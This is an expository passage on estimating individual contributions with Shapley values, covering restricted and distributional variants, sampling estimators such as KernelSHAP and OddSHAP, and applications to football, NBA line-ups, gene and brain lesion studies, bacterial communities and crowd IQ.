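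Suppose A and B each work with C but never speak to each other. Without C, they write separate articles, so the coalition of A and B is worth 40 + 40 = 80 instead of 50. The Myerson value gives the writers 35 each and C 20. If A and B start talking, all three are fully connected and the scores return to 30 each. The new link lowers each writer's score by 5 points. The two losses are equal because Myerson's fairness condition requires a link to raise or lower the scores of the two people it joins by the same amount.

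Myerson also proved that a new link never harms the people it joins if coalitions never lose by merging, a condition that the article does not meet.

C scores less than either writer, even though all cooperation passes through C, because we assume that the values of separate articles add up. If only the group's best article counted, A and B would be worth 40 without C, and the scores would be about 28.3 for each writer and 33.3 for C. So a score on a network measures the importance of a person's position only if the value function correctly describes what the disconnected parts achieve.

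Scoring each team separately is a special case of this method, in which each member is linked to all of their teammates and to no one on other teams.

### Which groups of footballers count

In the methods so far, the analyst knows the teams or links in advance. In *A Model-Based Restricted Shapley Value to Measure the Players' Contribution*, Cefis, Metulini and Carpita (2026) instead infer the possible contexts from what players did. They studied 8,421 attacks that ended in a shot in the 2022/23 season of Serie A, Italy's top league. The players who took part in an attack's passing form its coalition.

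Eighteen AC Milan outfield players can form 199,139 coalitions of one to ten people, but only 431 appeared in the data. These were not a random selection, because coaches choose players who suit each other and the tactics, and most attacks involve only part of the team. About 7% of the observed coalitions have nine or ten players, compared with nearly half of the possible ones. Cefis and colleagues therefore admit a context for a player only if adding that player produces a coalition that took a shot. They keep the Shapley weights but rescale them to add up to 1 over each player's admitted contexts.

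The value of a coalition comes from a statistical model of the probability that an attack ends in a goal. The model uses features such as the position and angle of the shot, the number of passes and the players' average rating for attacking skill. Often the data include a coalition with a player but not the same coalition without that player. The researchers then apply the model to an imaginary attack with the same features, changing only the number of players and their average rating.

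The published figure is the restricted score divided by its standard error, so it reflects both the size of a contribution and how precisely it was estimated. Among the 30 Milan and Napoli players who took part in enough attacks, Victor Osimhen of Napoli, the league's top scorer, had the highest figure, 4.84. Milan's forwards Olivier Giroud and Rafael Leão had 3.81 and 3.44, and the defender Fikayo Tomori had 2.95. Milan's Junior Messias had the lowest, −4.39, although he scored more goals than the quality of his shots would predict. Within each club, the ranking had a correlation of only about 0.4 with xGChain, an existing measure that credits everyone involved in an attack equally.

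Restricting the contexts keeps the score from depending on line-ups that no coach would choose, but the scores no longer add up to the team's total. The method also uses a different set of contexts for each player, so two equally good players can score differently because their coach uses them differently. If A worked only with C and B worked only alone, this method would give A 70 and B 40 (before dividing by the standard error), although A and B are interchangeable in the full table of values.

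The imaginary attacks are a more serious weakness. Removing a midfielder from an imaginary attack leaves the shot in the same place, so the midfielder gets no credit for the pass that put the striker in front of goal. The number of players has almost no influence in the model, so the midfielder's credit mostly reflects how their rating changes the average.

The values are not always comparable either. The researchers add up the goal probabilities of all the shots an observed coalition took, but they give an unobserved coalition only one imaginary shot. If a coalition took two shots, each with a 10% chance of a goal, and the same players without one member are given one imaginary shot with a 10% chance, that member gets credit for 0.1 goals despite making no difference to the chance of scoring from either shot. The effect is probably limited, since at least 323 of the 414 Milan coalitions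 in the final analysis occurred only once. The rankings are better as a description of how players fitted into the attacks their coaches chose than as a forecast of how they would do at another club.

### Drawing colleagues from a population

Another approach is to stop using any particular roster. Researchers who measure the value of data have a strong reason to want this. In their version of the game, the members are the examples used to train a predictive model, and a coalition's value is the model's accuracy after training on only the coalition's examples. An example's score then depends on the rest of the data set, which is awkward for someone who wants to sell the example to several buyers who have their own data.

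Ghorbani, Kim and Zou (2020) proposed the *distributional Shapley value* in *A Distributional Framework for Data Valuation*. It is a member's average Shapley value over groups of a fixed size m, where the other m − 1 members are drawn at random from a population. They prove that this equals the member's average marginal contribution to a random sample from that population whose size is equally likely to be any number from 0 to m − 1.

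Suppose A will work with one colleague, drawn from a large pool of writers like B and editors like C. A's Shapley value is 25 in a pair with a writer and 55 in a pair with an editor. If a proportion p of the pool are editors, A's distributional value is 25 + 30p:

| Share of editors in the pool | A's distributional value |
|---|---|
| 10% | 28 |
| 50% | 40 |
| 90% | 52 |

A's score no longer changes when a particular colleague is hired or leaves, but it still depends on the make-up of the pool and on the group size, m. If m were 1, for example, A would always work alone and score 40 whatever the pool contained.

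Ghorbani and colleagues show that small changes in the population have small effects on the score if replacing a member with a similar one makes little difference to performance. The more similar the two members are, the smaller that difference must be. The score then changes by no more than a fixed multiple of the distance between the old population and the new one. This is reassuring if a buyer's data resembles the seller's, but the score could still change a lot if the two come from very different sources.

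The researchers tested the idea on four data sets. Each buyer held 100 or 500 examples, and a seller offered the same number. The seller priced the examples without seeing the buyer's data, and the researchers compared those prices with Shapley values calculated from the two sets combined. The rankings generally agreed well. Where the correlation was only about 0.6, the two sides still roughly agreed on the value of the whole set. But the method assumes that buyers' data come from a distribution close to the seller's, so the test does not show what happens when the distributions differ more.

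Later work has concentrated on calculation and uncertainty. *Efficient computation and analysis of distributional Shapley values* (2020) criticised scores based on a fixed data set for ignoring the randomness of data and for requiring a lot of computation to update as new data arrive. *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* (2026) points out that the distributional methods value single examples and do not estimate how much a whole data provider's score would vary from one sample of its data to another.

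Like the Shapley value, a single member's distributional value does not show variation. An owner hiring for one post would want to know that A scores 25 with a writer and 55 with an editor, as well as the average.

### Near-copies

The reference group matters most when it contains someone who does almost the same work. Suppose the magazine has only A and C, and then hires exact copies of A, who add nothing once one of them is present. The group's value stays at 80 throughout:

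| Number of writers identical to A | Each writer scores | All the writers together | C scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 55 | 25 |
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 30 |
| 4 | 11.5 | 46 | 34 |
| 9 | 4.8 | 43 | 37 |

With nine identical writers, each one appears to contribute almost nothing, although the article would lose 70 points if they all left. A writer's leave-one-out contribution drops even more sharply, from 70 to 0 as soon as there is a second writer.

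C's score rises and the writers' combined score falls because only the first copy to arrive adds anything. With more copies, the first is likely to arrive earlier, so the writers' combined score depends more on what a writer adds when few others are present. This lowers their score here because A adds more after C has arrived, but it helps a member who adds most when few others are present. In the full team of A, B and C, an exact copy of A would raise the combined score of A and the copy from 30 to 35 and lower B's score from 30 to 22.5. So where scores determine pay, someone whose work overlaps with a rival's could earn more by registering twice.

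The Owen value removes this effect if the analyst puts the copies in one team. A and the copies then always score 55 in total and C scores 25, however many copies there are. But someone has to decide who counts as a copy. A and B cover mostly the same material, yet B still adds 10 points to an article by A and C, and treating A and B as a team raises their combined score from 60 to 65.

Near-copies also show a limit of drawing contexts from a population. Ghorbani and colleagues prove that similar members receive similar distributional values, under the same condition as before. These values are consistent because an extra copy on one roster doesn't change them, but for the same reason a buyer can't use them to detect duplicates. If half the pool are editors, A's value is 40 to a magazine that will pair A with one random colleague. A magazine whose only employee is an exact copy of A would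 gain nothing by hiring A, but it can find that out only by using its own staff as the reference group.

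## Estimating contributions when most coalitions were never observed

The article has only eight coalitions, so a magazine could test them all. A group of twenty has more than a million, and an analyst may be unable to evaluate every one. If the members are inputs to a computer model, the analyst can evaluate any coalition but doesn't have time to evaluate them all, and sampling works well. If the members are basketball players or regions of a patient's brain, most coalitions have never existed and the analyst can't create them. The analyst then has to guess their values from the coalitions that did exist, and the accuracy of the scores depends on those guesses.

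### Sampling orders of arrival

The Shapley value is an average over all orders of arrival, so an analyst can estimate it from a random sample of orders. This method, *permutation sampling*, has four steps:

1. Put the members in a random order.
2. Add them one at a time, evaluating the coalition after each arrival.
3. Credit each member with the change in value on arrival.
4. Repeat with new random orders, and average each member's credits.

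Suppose the first three orders drawn for the article are C-A-B, A-B-C and B-C-A. A's credits are 70, 40 and 10, which average 40. B's average is 20 and C's is 30. The true scores are 30 each, so three orders aren't enough for accurate estimates, but the estimates already add up to 90 because the credits in every order do.

The number of orders needed depends on how widely a member's contributions vary. As *Fair Division by Contribution* (2026) explains for a problem of sharing resources, the credits from separate orders are independent draws between fixed limits, and their expected value is the Shapley value. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of such draws, then limits the chance of a large error. If a member's contributions span a range R, the chance that the average of K orders is wrong by ε or more is at most

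2 exp(−2Kε² / R²)

A's contributions run from 10 to 70, a range of 60 points. To have 95% confidence that the error is under 2 points, we set the formula equal to 0.05 and solve for K:

K = 60² × ln 40 / (2 × 2²) ≈ 1,660

A group of three has only six orders, so 1,660 is far more than needed. But the formula does not depend on group size, so 1,660 orders are also enough for a member of a group of twenty whose contributions span 60 points. Each order needs at most 19 new evaluations, since the empty coalition and the full group need to be evaluated only once. That makes 31,540 evaluations, about 3% of the million coalitions. To have 95% confidence in all twenty scores at once, the analyst needs about 3,010 orders.

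Halving the error takes four times as many orders. The bound is conservative because it uses only the range of A's contributions. Their standard deviation is about 22 points, so about 480 orders should be enough under the usual normal approximation.

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, used 1,000 random orders to rate the parts of a small network that plays the arcade game Space Invaders. They could switch off any combination of artificial neurons and run the game again. Switching off only one neuron barely changed the network's game score, yet that neuron had the highest Shapley value.

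### Getting more from each evaluation

In permutation sampling, each evaluation helps score at most two members, the one who has just joined and the one who joins next. Many newer methods use every evaluation to score everyone. They rely on Shapley values also being the solution to a fitting problem. Among all sets of fixed individual amounts that add up to the full group's value, the Shapley values come closest to the values of the other coalitions, if very small and very large coalitions get the most weight. For the article, the closest amounts are 30, 30 and 30, even though they wrongly predict 60 for every pair. KernelSHAP, a widely used method from 2017, solves this fitting problem with a sample of coalitions.

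KernelSHAP becomes much more accurate if the analyst evaluates each sampled coalition together with its complement, which contains everyone the coalition leaves out. Researchers knew this from experience before *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) explained it by showing that Shapley values depend only on the differences between coalitions and their complements. If A's score alone rose from 40 to 50 and B and C's joint score rose from 80 to 90, the difference between the two scores would stay the same. A's four contributions would change from 40, 10, 70 and 10 to 50, 10, 70 and 0, but everyone's Shapley value would still be 30. Evaluating both coalitions in a pair lets the analyst discard the part of the value function that doesn't affect the Shapley values.

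Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026) had already found part of the explanation in *PolySHAP*. They proved that fitting individual amounts to paired coalitions gives exactly the same estimates as fitting a model that adds a term for every pair of members. Their method, also called PolySHAP, includes such interaction terms explicitly.

OddSHAP, proposed in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, fits only the differences in value between coalitions and their complements, and picks out the interactions that seem to matter most. The researchers compared it with ten other methods on eight problems with 14 to 101 members, allowing roughly 100 evaluations per member. OddSHAP wasn't the most accurate method on every problem, but it had the best average rank, 1.5, compared with 5.6 for permutation sampling. On the largest problem, its mean squared error was about a twentieth of permutation sampling's.

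A fitted model can be wrong in ways that more data won't fix. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, correct for this. They fit a model whose Shapley values are easy to calculate, such as a collection of decision trees, then estimate the Shapley values of the model's errors from sampled coalitions and add the two sets of values. This works because Shapley values are additive and the true value function is the model plus its errors. If the fitting and the correction use different coalitions, the estimates are right on average even when the model is poor. The method's error was up to 11 times lower than permutation sampling's, but the decision-tree version does badly when few evaluations are available.

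The methods so far decide how to sample before seeing any results. *ShaplEIG* (Rundel, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2026) chooses each coalition using the results of earlier evaluations. Its statistical model assumes that coalitions with similar members have similar values, and gives an uncertainty for every prediction. The method next evaluates the coalition expected to most reduce the uncertainty about the Shapley values. This helps when each evaluation takes a long time, for example when it means retraining a model, but the calculations between evaluations can themselves take hours or days. A faster version, *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, November 2026), also uses differences in value between a coalition and its complement. It cuts the computing between evaluations by a factor of up to 1,634. Given the same total time, it is on average more accurate than the non-adaptive methods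 if each evaluation takes at least a tenth of a second and a few thousand evaluations are enough.

### Filling in coalitions that nobody observed

All of these methods assume that the analyst can ask for the value of any coalition. Suppose instead that the magazine has never published an article by A and B without C, and has records of the other seven coalitions, counting the empty one. The analyst has to guess one number, and every score depends on it:

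| How the analyst fills in A and B | Value of A and B | A and B each score | C scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add their solo scores | 80 | 35 | 20 |
| Assume that only individuals and pairs have effects | 20 | 25 | 40 |
| Publish the article and find out | 50 | 30 | 30 |

The guess of 20 comes from a model that fits every observed coalition exactly. It attributes the whole shortfall in the full team to a clash between A and B, but half of that shortfall involves all three people. So a model can fit the available data perfectly and still get the missing values wrong. Here C can rank first or last depending on one missing value out of eight.

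Biologists face this problem when they disable parts of an organism to find out what each part does. Because one gene can often take over from another, they also disable several at once. *Multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis* treats the intact parts as a coalition and the organism's performance as its value. It trains a statistical model on the combinations already tested, uses the model to predict performance for the rest, and calculates Shapley values from the measured and predicted performance.

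In *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005) applied the method to five yeast genes that help repair DNA. They measured performance as the survival of yeast colonies after ultraviolet exposure, compared with normal yeast. They had data for 21 of the 32 possible combinations of intact genes. To test the model, they repeatedly hid one measurement and predicted it from the others. These predictions accounted for 79.6% of the variation in survival.

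They then reduced the completed table to a short list of dividends:

| Genes that must all be intact | Share of normal performance |
|---|---|
| *RAD18* and *REV3* | 0.26 |
| *RAD18* and *RAD24* | 0.17 |
| *RAD18* and *ELG1* | 0.12 |
| *RAD18*, *REV3* and *RAD24* | 0.20 |
| *RAD18*, *REV3* and *ELG1* | 0.15 |
| *RAD18*, *RAD24* and *ELG1* | 0.10 |

Dividing each dividend equally gives Shapley values of 0.425 for *RAD18*, 0.247 for *REV3*, 0.185 for *RAD24* and 0.143 for *ELG1*. The fifth gene, *CTF18*, gets zero in this simplified version, although the full analysis gave it 4% of the credit. *RAD18* appears in every row, so in this formula no repair happens without it. *RAD24* and *ELG1* are useful even when *REV3* is missing, which led the researchers to suggest that an untested gene does part of the same job as *REV3*.

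The paper's other example was missing far more measurements. Earlier researchers had used a laser to destroy pairs of sensory neurons in a worm, then recorded how well it moved towards various chemicals. They had tested 31 of the 256 possible combinations of eight pairs. The model's predictions accounted for 65% to 80% of the variation in measurements withheld from it, depending on the chemical. The ASE pair mattered most for every chemical. The ASH pair had a negative score, which means the worm would on average find its target more easily without that pair.

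Kaufman and colleagues argue that the scores are more accurate than the predictions behind them, because a Shapley value averages many predictions and their errors tend to cancel out. They add that the errors must not lean in one direction. This is hard to check because hiding a measurement tests the model only on combinations that someone chose to measure, and the other 225 may differ from them systematically.

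### Tests with a known answer

Nobody knows the true contributions in a real brain, so Zavaglia, Malherbe and colleagues (2024) simulated them in *Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches*. They took the actual patterns of damage in 581 stroke patients, with the brain divided into 41 areas. They then defined functions that depended on only one or two areas and gave each patient the performance score that their damage implied. A good method should credit only the areas on which the function depended.

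Comparing patients with and without damage to each area, one area at a time, did badly. Even when a single area was responsible, this comparison classified only 48% of areas correctly as contributing or not. A stroke usually damages neighbouring areas together, so an area that does nothing can look important because of its neighbour. Multi-perturbation analysis did much better, but its success depended on the kind of function:

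| Areas responsible | Effect of damage | Areas classified correctly | Credit given to wrong areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | All or nothing | 100% | 0% |
| One | In proportion | 95% | 7% |
| Two, both needed | All or nothing | 100% | 0% |
| Two, both needed | In proportion | 59% | 18% |
| Two, either is enough | All or nothing | 93% | 12% |
| Two, averaged | In proportion | 64% | 19% |

A decision tree filled in the missing combinations. It splits patients by yes-or-no questions, which probably explains why it did best when an area was either working or not. The last row is more worrying. The score there is a plain average of the two areas' condition, so the areas don't interact, yet the method still misclassified more than a third of the brain.

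Noise made the estimates worse in a way the accuracy figure doesn't show. In one test, either of two areas was enough for normal performance, but half of the patients who had lost both still performed normally. The method classified 97% of areas correctly, because most areas contribute nothing and are easy to rule out, but it assigned 53% of the credit to the wrong areas.

Researchers now use the method on much finer maps of the brain. Toba, Malherbe and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of clinical anatomical correlates of motor deficits in stroke*, studied weakness of the left arm and leg in 272 patients. Their map had 150 regions and one more for the rest of the brain, which makes more than 10⁴⁵ combinations. They trained a model on the 272 patients and used it to evaluate the coalitions formed in 1,000 random orders of arrival. The internal capsule, the corticospinal tract and a pathway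 to the cerebellum scored highest. This result is plausible, because the corticospinal tract is known to be the main route for voluntary movement.

The model predicted 95% of patients correctly, compared with a chance level of 80% that the paper obtained by shuffling the patients' scores. That is an easier standard to beat than a rule that predicts no weakness for anyone, which would have been right 89% of the time because only 30 of the patients had left-sided weakness.

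### Ignoring the larger interactions

Instead of using a general-purpose prediction model, the analyst can assume that most dividends are zero. *Evaluating and Rewarding Teamwork Using Cooperative Game Abstractions* (Yan, Kroer and Peysakhovich, 2020) keeps the dividends of coalitions with up to k members and sets the rest to zero. With k = 1, the model is additive. With k = 2, it has a weight for each individual and each pair, and a team's predicted value is the sum of all the weights inside it. A group of twenty then needs 210 weights instead of more than a million. The analyst chooses the weights that best fit the observed teams. Each member's Shapley value is then their own weight plus half the weight of each pair they belong to.

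Suppose the true value function has no dividends for coalitions larger than k. The researchers proved that an analyst can then find the weights from the values of every team at k different sizes, provided that each size is at least k and smaller than the full group. They also proved that with fewer than k sizes, many different sets of weights may fit the data equally well. For a model with pair weights, where k is 2, the analyst therefore needs teams of two sizes.

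The researchers tested the model on software agents. A team of three agents had to reach three landmarks without colliding, which requires them to agree on who goes where. They trained 12 teams and then evaluated all 7,140 teams of three possible from the 36 agents. They fitted the models to half of these teams and tested them on 40%. The additive model had a mean squared error of 0.79, and adding pair weights reduced this to 0.07. DeepSet, a neural network designed to predict the values of sets, reached 0.042, but it doesn't provide Shapley values directly.

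The pair weights also helped choose teams. For each agent, the researchers asked the models to pick two teammates from outside its original team. The model with pair weights typically chose teams that achieved more than 95% of the best possible score, while the additive model chose poor teams. The weights also showed that agents trained together were strong complements.

The results were very different for professional basketball. Yan and colleagues collected 7,380 games from six NBA seasons and represented each team by its five starting players. The data recorded only who won, so the models estimated each side's chance of winning from the difference in strength between the two line-ups. Guessing 50% every time gives a prediction error of 0.693. The additive model's error was 0.631, and adding pair weights reduced it to 0.627. Adding weights for groups of three did not help, and DeepSet's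 error was 0.63. The models picked the winner about 65% of the time.

This may mean that a basketball team is roughly the sum of its players, but real interactions could easily be lost in the data, because a starting line-up plays only part of a game and a win or loss is a crude measure of how well it played. The players' Shapley values correlated well with salaries and with two standard statistics of player value, which suggests that the model can tell good players from bad ones. These correlations are weak evidence that the model divides credit correctly between individuals and pairs, and the next calculation shows that these data alone are not enough to do so.

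### When every team is the same size

Lowering one player's own weight by 4 and raising each of that player's pair weights by 1 doesn't change how well a set of weights fits the results of five-player teams. Every team that includes the player also includes four teammates, so its total changes by −4 + 4 = 0, and the totals of teams without the player don't change either. But the player's Shapley value within the team changes by −4 + ½ × 4 = −2, and each teammate's rises by ½.

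Repeating the adjustment produces very different descriptions of the same player:

| Own weight | Weight with each teammate | Added to four teammates | Shapley value in the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 6 | 1 | 10 | 8 |
| 0 | 2.5 | 10 | 5 |

The player in the top row adds the same amount to any team, while the one in the bottom row adds nothing alone and depends entirely on teammates. No record of five-player teams, however long, can distinguish the two, even though twenty players can form 15,504 such teams, far more than the 210 weights. A single observation of the player with three teammates would distinguish them, since the player would add 10 in the top row and 7.5 in the bottom row.

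The direction of the error depends on the size of the reference group. If we score the player within a squad of nine instead of a team of five, the original adjustment doesn't change the player's score, because −4 + ½ × 8 = 0. In a squad of twenty, it raises the score by 5.5.

Yan and colleagues knew that NBA teams all have the same size, and they used a penalty on large weights to select one solution from the many that fit. This produces a definite answer, but the selection depends on the penalty rather than the data. Suppose one player adds 10 to every team they join and nobody else adds anything. If the analyst observes every possible team of five and picks the smallest weights that fit, the player's Shapley value in a team is about 6.7 in a league of ten players and 7.6 in a league of twenty, even though the player's effect on every team is the same in both leagues.

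The software agents had the same problem, because all 7,140 teams had three members. The model could still choose good teammates, since predictions for other teams of three are unaffected. The finding about agents trained together also holds. Adjustments of this kind shift all of an agent's pair weights by the same amount, so they can't create a pattern in which particular partners fit together. But the adjustments do make the individual Shapley values somewhat arbitrary.

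The later method PolySHAP fits the same kind of truncated model but lets the analyst choose the coalitions, which vary widely in size. It weights them so that its Shapley values approach the true ones as the number of coalitions grows, even if the larger interactions it ignores are real. An analyst of past basketball games can't choose which coalitions to observe.

People who never work apart cause a similar difficulty even in an additive model, because the data show only their combined contribution. *Teams* (Bonhomme, 2021) studies how to infer individual contributions when only the team's output is recorded, as with economists who write papers together. If an economist writes both alone and with a colleague, subtracting the solo output from the joint output gives the colleague's contribution, which then helps to estimate those of the colleague's other co-authors. But replacing one player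 with another in a team of five reveals only the difference between their contributions, not the size of either.

### Line-ups that coaches choose

Even when the data include teams of every size, the observed teams may be a misleading sample because somebody chose them for a reason. Yan and colleagues mention that a coach may rest a star against a weak opponent to avoid injury. Suppose that the star adds 10 points to the team's margin. The team beats a weak opponent by 15 without the star, then loses to a strong one by 5 with the star, instead of by 15. Simply comparing the two games would suggest that the star lowers the team's margin by 20 points.

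Basketball analysts have long known about part of this problem. A player's *plus-minus* is the team's points minus the opponents' points while that player is on the court. As *Possession-Level Player Impact in the Pre-Play-by-Play NBA Era* (2026) explains, an ordinary player on a dominant team gets a good plus-minus by playing with better teammates. *Adjusted plus-minus*, introduced in 2004, fits an additive model to every stretch of play, with a term for each player on both sides. This corrects for the strength of teammates and opponents, so it would remove the error in the rested-star example.

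The model can't correct for things that the coach knew but the data don't include. Bonhomme's required assumption is that people may choose teammates based on ability, but not on anything else that affects the result, such as advance knowledge that a project is promising. Strong researchers may therefore work mostly with one another. But if the best-connected economist joins only papers that are already going well, the model will credit that economist with the papers' success. Randomly assigning people to teams would guarantee the assumption, but coaches and economists don't form teams at random.

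Selection also hides bad combinations. A coach who sees in practice that two players get in each other's way won't start them together, so there are no games from which to estimate their negative pair weight. A penalised model then leaves that weight near zero and predicts that the two would play as well together as their individual weights suggest. This may partly explain why pair weights added so little in the NBA data. The software agent data didn't have this gap, because the researchers tried every combination.

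### Noise in the values themselves

So far we have assumed that an observed coalition's value is known exactly. In practice, the same team does better on some days than on others, and most teams play together too little for this to average out. According to *Lineup Regularized Adjusted Plus-Minus (L-RAPM)* (Petridis and Pelechrinis, 2026), an NBA team uses more than 600 line-ups in a season. In 2023–24, the average line-up had about 17 possessions in attack and 17 in defence. Over 17 possessions, one three-point shot changes a line-up's scoring rate by almost 18 points per 100 possessions, which is more than the gap of about 13 between the league's best and worst attacking teams.

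Subtracting one noisy value from another increases the noise. If each score in the article table had an independent error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the error in a leave-one-out contribution would have a standard deviation of about 14. The Shapley value averages several differences, so its error would have a standard deviation of only about 7. Yan and colleagues proved that the squared errors in the Shapley values of n members add up to at most 2/n times the total squared error in the coalitions' values. The sum reaches this limit only when the errors in the coalitions' values follow a particular pattern, and it is much smaller when those errors are spread evenly over the coalitions.

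Noise also makes people's estimated contributions vary more than their true ones. An economist who has written only three papers can look brilliant because of one lucky paper. Bonhomme estimates how much of the variation comes from luck and subtracts it, and finds that this correction matters in practice.

Petridis and Pelechrinis deal with noise by first estimating each line-up's rating as the league average plus its five players' ratings from the previous season. They then adjust this estimate using the line-up's own results, which count for more the more it has played. This method predicted later possessions better than the raw ratings did, especially for line-ups with little time together. For line-ups that had never played before, its error was about 5% lower than if the league average had been used as the prediction. Once a line-up had played several hundred possessions, the raw rating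 was almost as good.

The additive starting guess improves prediction but makes teamwork harder to study, because a line-up that has hardly played gets a rating close to the sum of its players' ratings, whether or not they play well together.

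## What studies that vary the company have found

If a group is small enough, experimenters can form every possible coalition and leave none missing. Few have done so, because each extra member doubles the number of coalitions. Studies of people usually put each person into several different groups instead and look for what stays the same across them.

### Every combination of eight bacterial strains

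Diaz-Colunga, Catalan and colleagues (2026), in *Full factorial construction of synthetic microbial communities*, grew all 256 combinations of eight strains of the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. They added the same amount of a strain to every mixture that contained it and replaced absent strains with salt solution. After 40 hours, they measured how much light each culture absorbed, which rises with the amount of bacteria in it. They ran the whole experiment three times.

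The researchers first tried their procedure on eight paints and food colourings. These should not affect one another, so a mixture should absorb as much light as the total its ingredients absorb separately. The measurements differed from that total by 5.8% on average, about what small pipetting errors would produce. The bacterial mixtures were much further from the sum of their strains, so pipetting errors can't explain the difference.

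Each strain's effect on absorbance varied widely across the 128 possible combinations of the other strains, both in size and in whether it raised or lowered absorbance. The interaction between two strains also changed with the other strains present. Even so, the effects of single strains and interactions among a few strains accounted for most of the variation between mixtures. A model of these bacteria therefore needs to include interactions, but it can leave out those among many strains with little loss of accuracy.

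Average absorbance peaked in mixtures of three strains. The best mixture contained strains 1, 3 and 4 and had an absorbance of 1.294. Strains 1 and 3 without strain 4 reached 1.291, and repeated measurements of these mixtures had standard deviations of 0.05 to 0.07, so strain 4's contribution to the best mixture was too small to distinguish from zero. Diaz-Colunga and colleagues point out that many mixtures did about equally well.

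They also warn that absorbance is proportional to the amount of bacteria only when there are few of them. If a dense culture absorbs less light than its amount of bacteria would suggest, a strain added to it will seem to contribute less than it does. The researchers avoid this problem by treating absorbance itself as the performance measure. The interactions they report are therefore in absorbance, and interactions in the amount of bacteria could be weaker or stronger.

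### Why strong groups gain less

For each strain, the researchers fitted a straight line that predicts its marginal contribution using only the context's own performance. Across the eight strains, the lines had an average R² of 0.54. Biologists call this kind of dependence *global epistasis*, a term from genetics, where the benefit of a mutation often depends on how fit the organism already is.

The same calculation for writer A in the article example gives the line 52 − 0.6 × (value of the context), with an R² of 0.56:

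| Context | Value of the context | A adds | The line predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | 0 | 40 | 52 |
| C | 10 | 70 | 46 |
| B | 40 | 10 | 28 |
| B and C | 80 | 10 | 4 |

The line shows that A tends to add less to better articles. It doesn't show that A is most useful to an editor who has nothing to edit, because it doesn't depend on who is in the context.

An R² of about 0.5 is also weaker evidence of a real relationship than it seems, because the context's performance enters the calculation twice, as the predictor and as the number subtracted to find the contribution. If every mixture had a random value unrelated to its members, a context with an unusually high value would still tend to get worse when a strain joined. The line would have a slope of about −1 and an R² of about 0.5. Diaz-Colunga and colleagues compared their results with those from random values and found a different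 pattern, which is better evidence of a real relationship than the R² of 0.54.

Kuehn (2026), in *Global epistasis in ecosystems arises from resource constraints*, proposes an explanation based on competition for food. Suppose a group of species turns a fixed supply of carbon, C₀, into some product, and makes an amount F. A newcomer takes a share α of the carbon and makes β units of product from each unit of carbon. It therefore produces αC₀β. The others lose a share α of their carbon, so their output falls by αF. The newcomer's marginal contribution is approximately

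αC₀β − αF

For example, suppose the supply is 100 units of carbon, and the newcomer takes 20% of it and makes half a unit of product from each unit, or 10 units in total. If the others made 30 units before, they lose 6, and the group gains 4 overall. If they made 70, they lose 14, and the group is 4 units worse off. The same newcomer therefore helps groups that use carbon less efficiently than it does and harms groups that use it more efficiently.

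The formula assumes the newcomer takes the same share in every context and takes it from all the others in proportion. In Kuehn's simulations of ten-species communities, a fast-growing newcomer took most from the slow growers, which made the lines steeper than the formula predicts, though still roughly straight.

The pattern doesn't hold in other arrangements. If some species live on one food and some on another, a newcomer competes only with those that share its food, so it can contribute different amounts to two contexts with the same performance. If a newcomer makes the others more efficient, its contribution can rise with the context's performance. In the article example, the editor, C, adds 10 points alone but 40 to any context that includes a writer.

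Kuehn argues from algebra and simulations, without new experiments. Competition for food is therefore a plausible explanation for the pattern among the eight strains, but nobody has yet shown that it is the cause.

### One species that needs the others

An earlier experiment with bacteria shows more clearly when simple addition works. In *High-order interactions distort the functional landscape of microbial consortia*, Sanchez-Gorostiaga, Bajić and colleagues (2019) studied six species of soil bacteria that release enzymes to break down starch. A group's value was the rate at which its enzymes broke down the starch.

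When the researchers grew the species separately and mixed only the liquids containing the enzymes, each pair's rate was close to the sum of the two separate rates, with a correlation of 0.97. The enzymes themselves therefore do not interact, and any large departure from that sum must come from the species growing together.

How well the sum of the members' solo rates predicted a group's rate depended on one species, *Paenibacillus polymyxa*. In 25 groups without it, the typical error was 1.5 units. In 28 groups with it, the typical error was 17.4 units, and the predictions were much too low.

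*P. polymyxa* can't make the vitamin biotin and grows poorly by itself. Any of the other five species helps it grow, and it then releases far more enzyme. A second helper makes little difference. Each pair with *P. polymyxa* therefore has a positive interaction, but adding up these interactions in a larger group counts the same help more than once. For *P. polymyxa* with *Bacillus subtilis* and *Bacillus mojavensis*, the solo rates plus the pair interactions came to 53.2, while the measured rate was 24.2.

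The article has the same structure. Its solo scores and pair dividends add up to 120 instead of 90 because they count C's editing twice.

The five *Bacillus* species competed strongly, and their populations in mixtures differed from those they reached alone, so cell numbers were far from additive. Their starch-digestion rates were still close to additive, because above a certain population size extra cells release little more enzyme, and nearly all the populations were above that size. When the researchers instead assumed that enzyme output was proportional to population, the typical error for these groups rose from 1.5 to 12.3. An additive value function is therefore poor evidence that the members do not interact.

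### Equal ability, unequal contribution

Coalitions of people are much easier to evaluate if the members never have to meet. In *Crowd IQ*, Bachrach, Graepel and colleagues (2012) used the answers of 138 British teenagers to a standard intelligence test. Each of its 60 questions shows a pattern with a missing piece and asks which piece fits. The researchers could form any crowd on paper by taking its members' most common answer to each question, breaking ties by a fixed order of the options. They marked the crowd's answers as if one person had given them and converted the result to an IQ score.

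Crowds of 14 had an average IQ of about 115, compared with 100 for individuals, and larger crowds did little better. Crowds of people with similar IQs beat even their cleverest member. In crowds drawn from the whole sample, the other members' votes usually brought the score below what the cleverest member would have achieved alone.

Bachrach and colleagues defined a person's *contextual IQ* as their Shapley value in the game with all 138 people. Contextual IQ tended to be higher for people with higher IQs, but it varied greatly among people with the same IQ. Among those with an IQ of 105, it ranged from negative to very high.

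An above-average person can lower a crowd's performance because a vote matters only when the result is close. Most people get the easy questions right, so one more correct vote doesn't change the result. On a hard question, one more vote for a popular mistake can defeat the correct answer. Two people with the same number of correct answers can make very different contributions, depending on which questions they get right.

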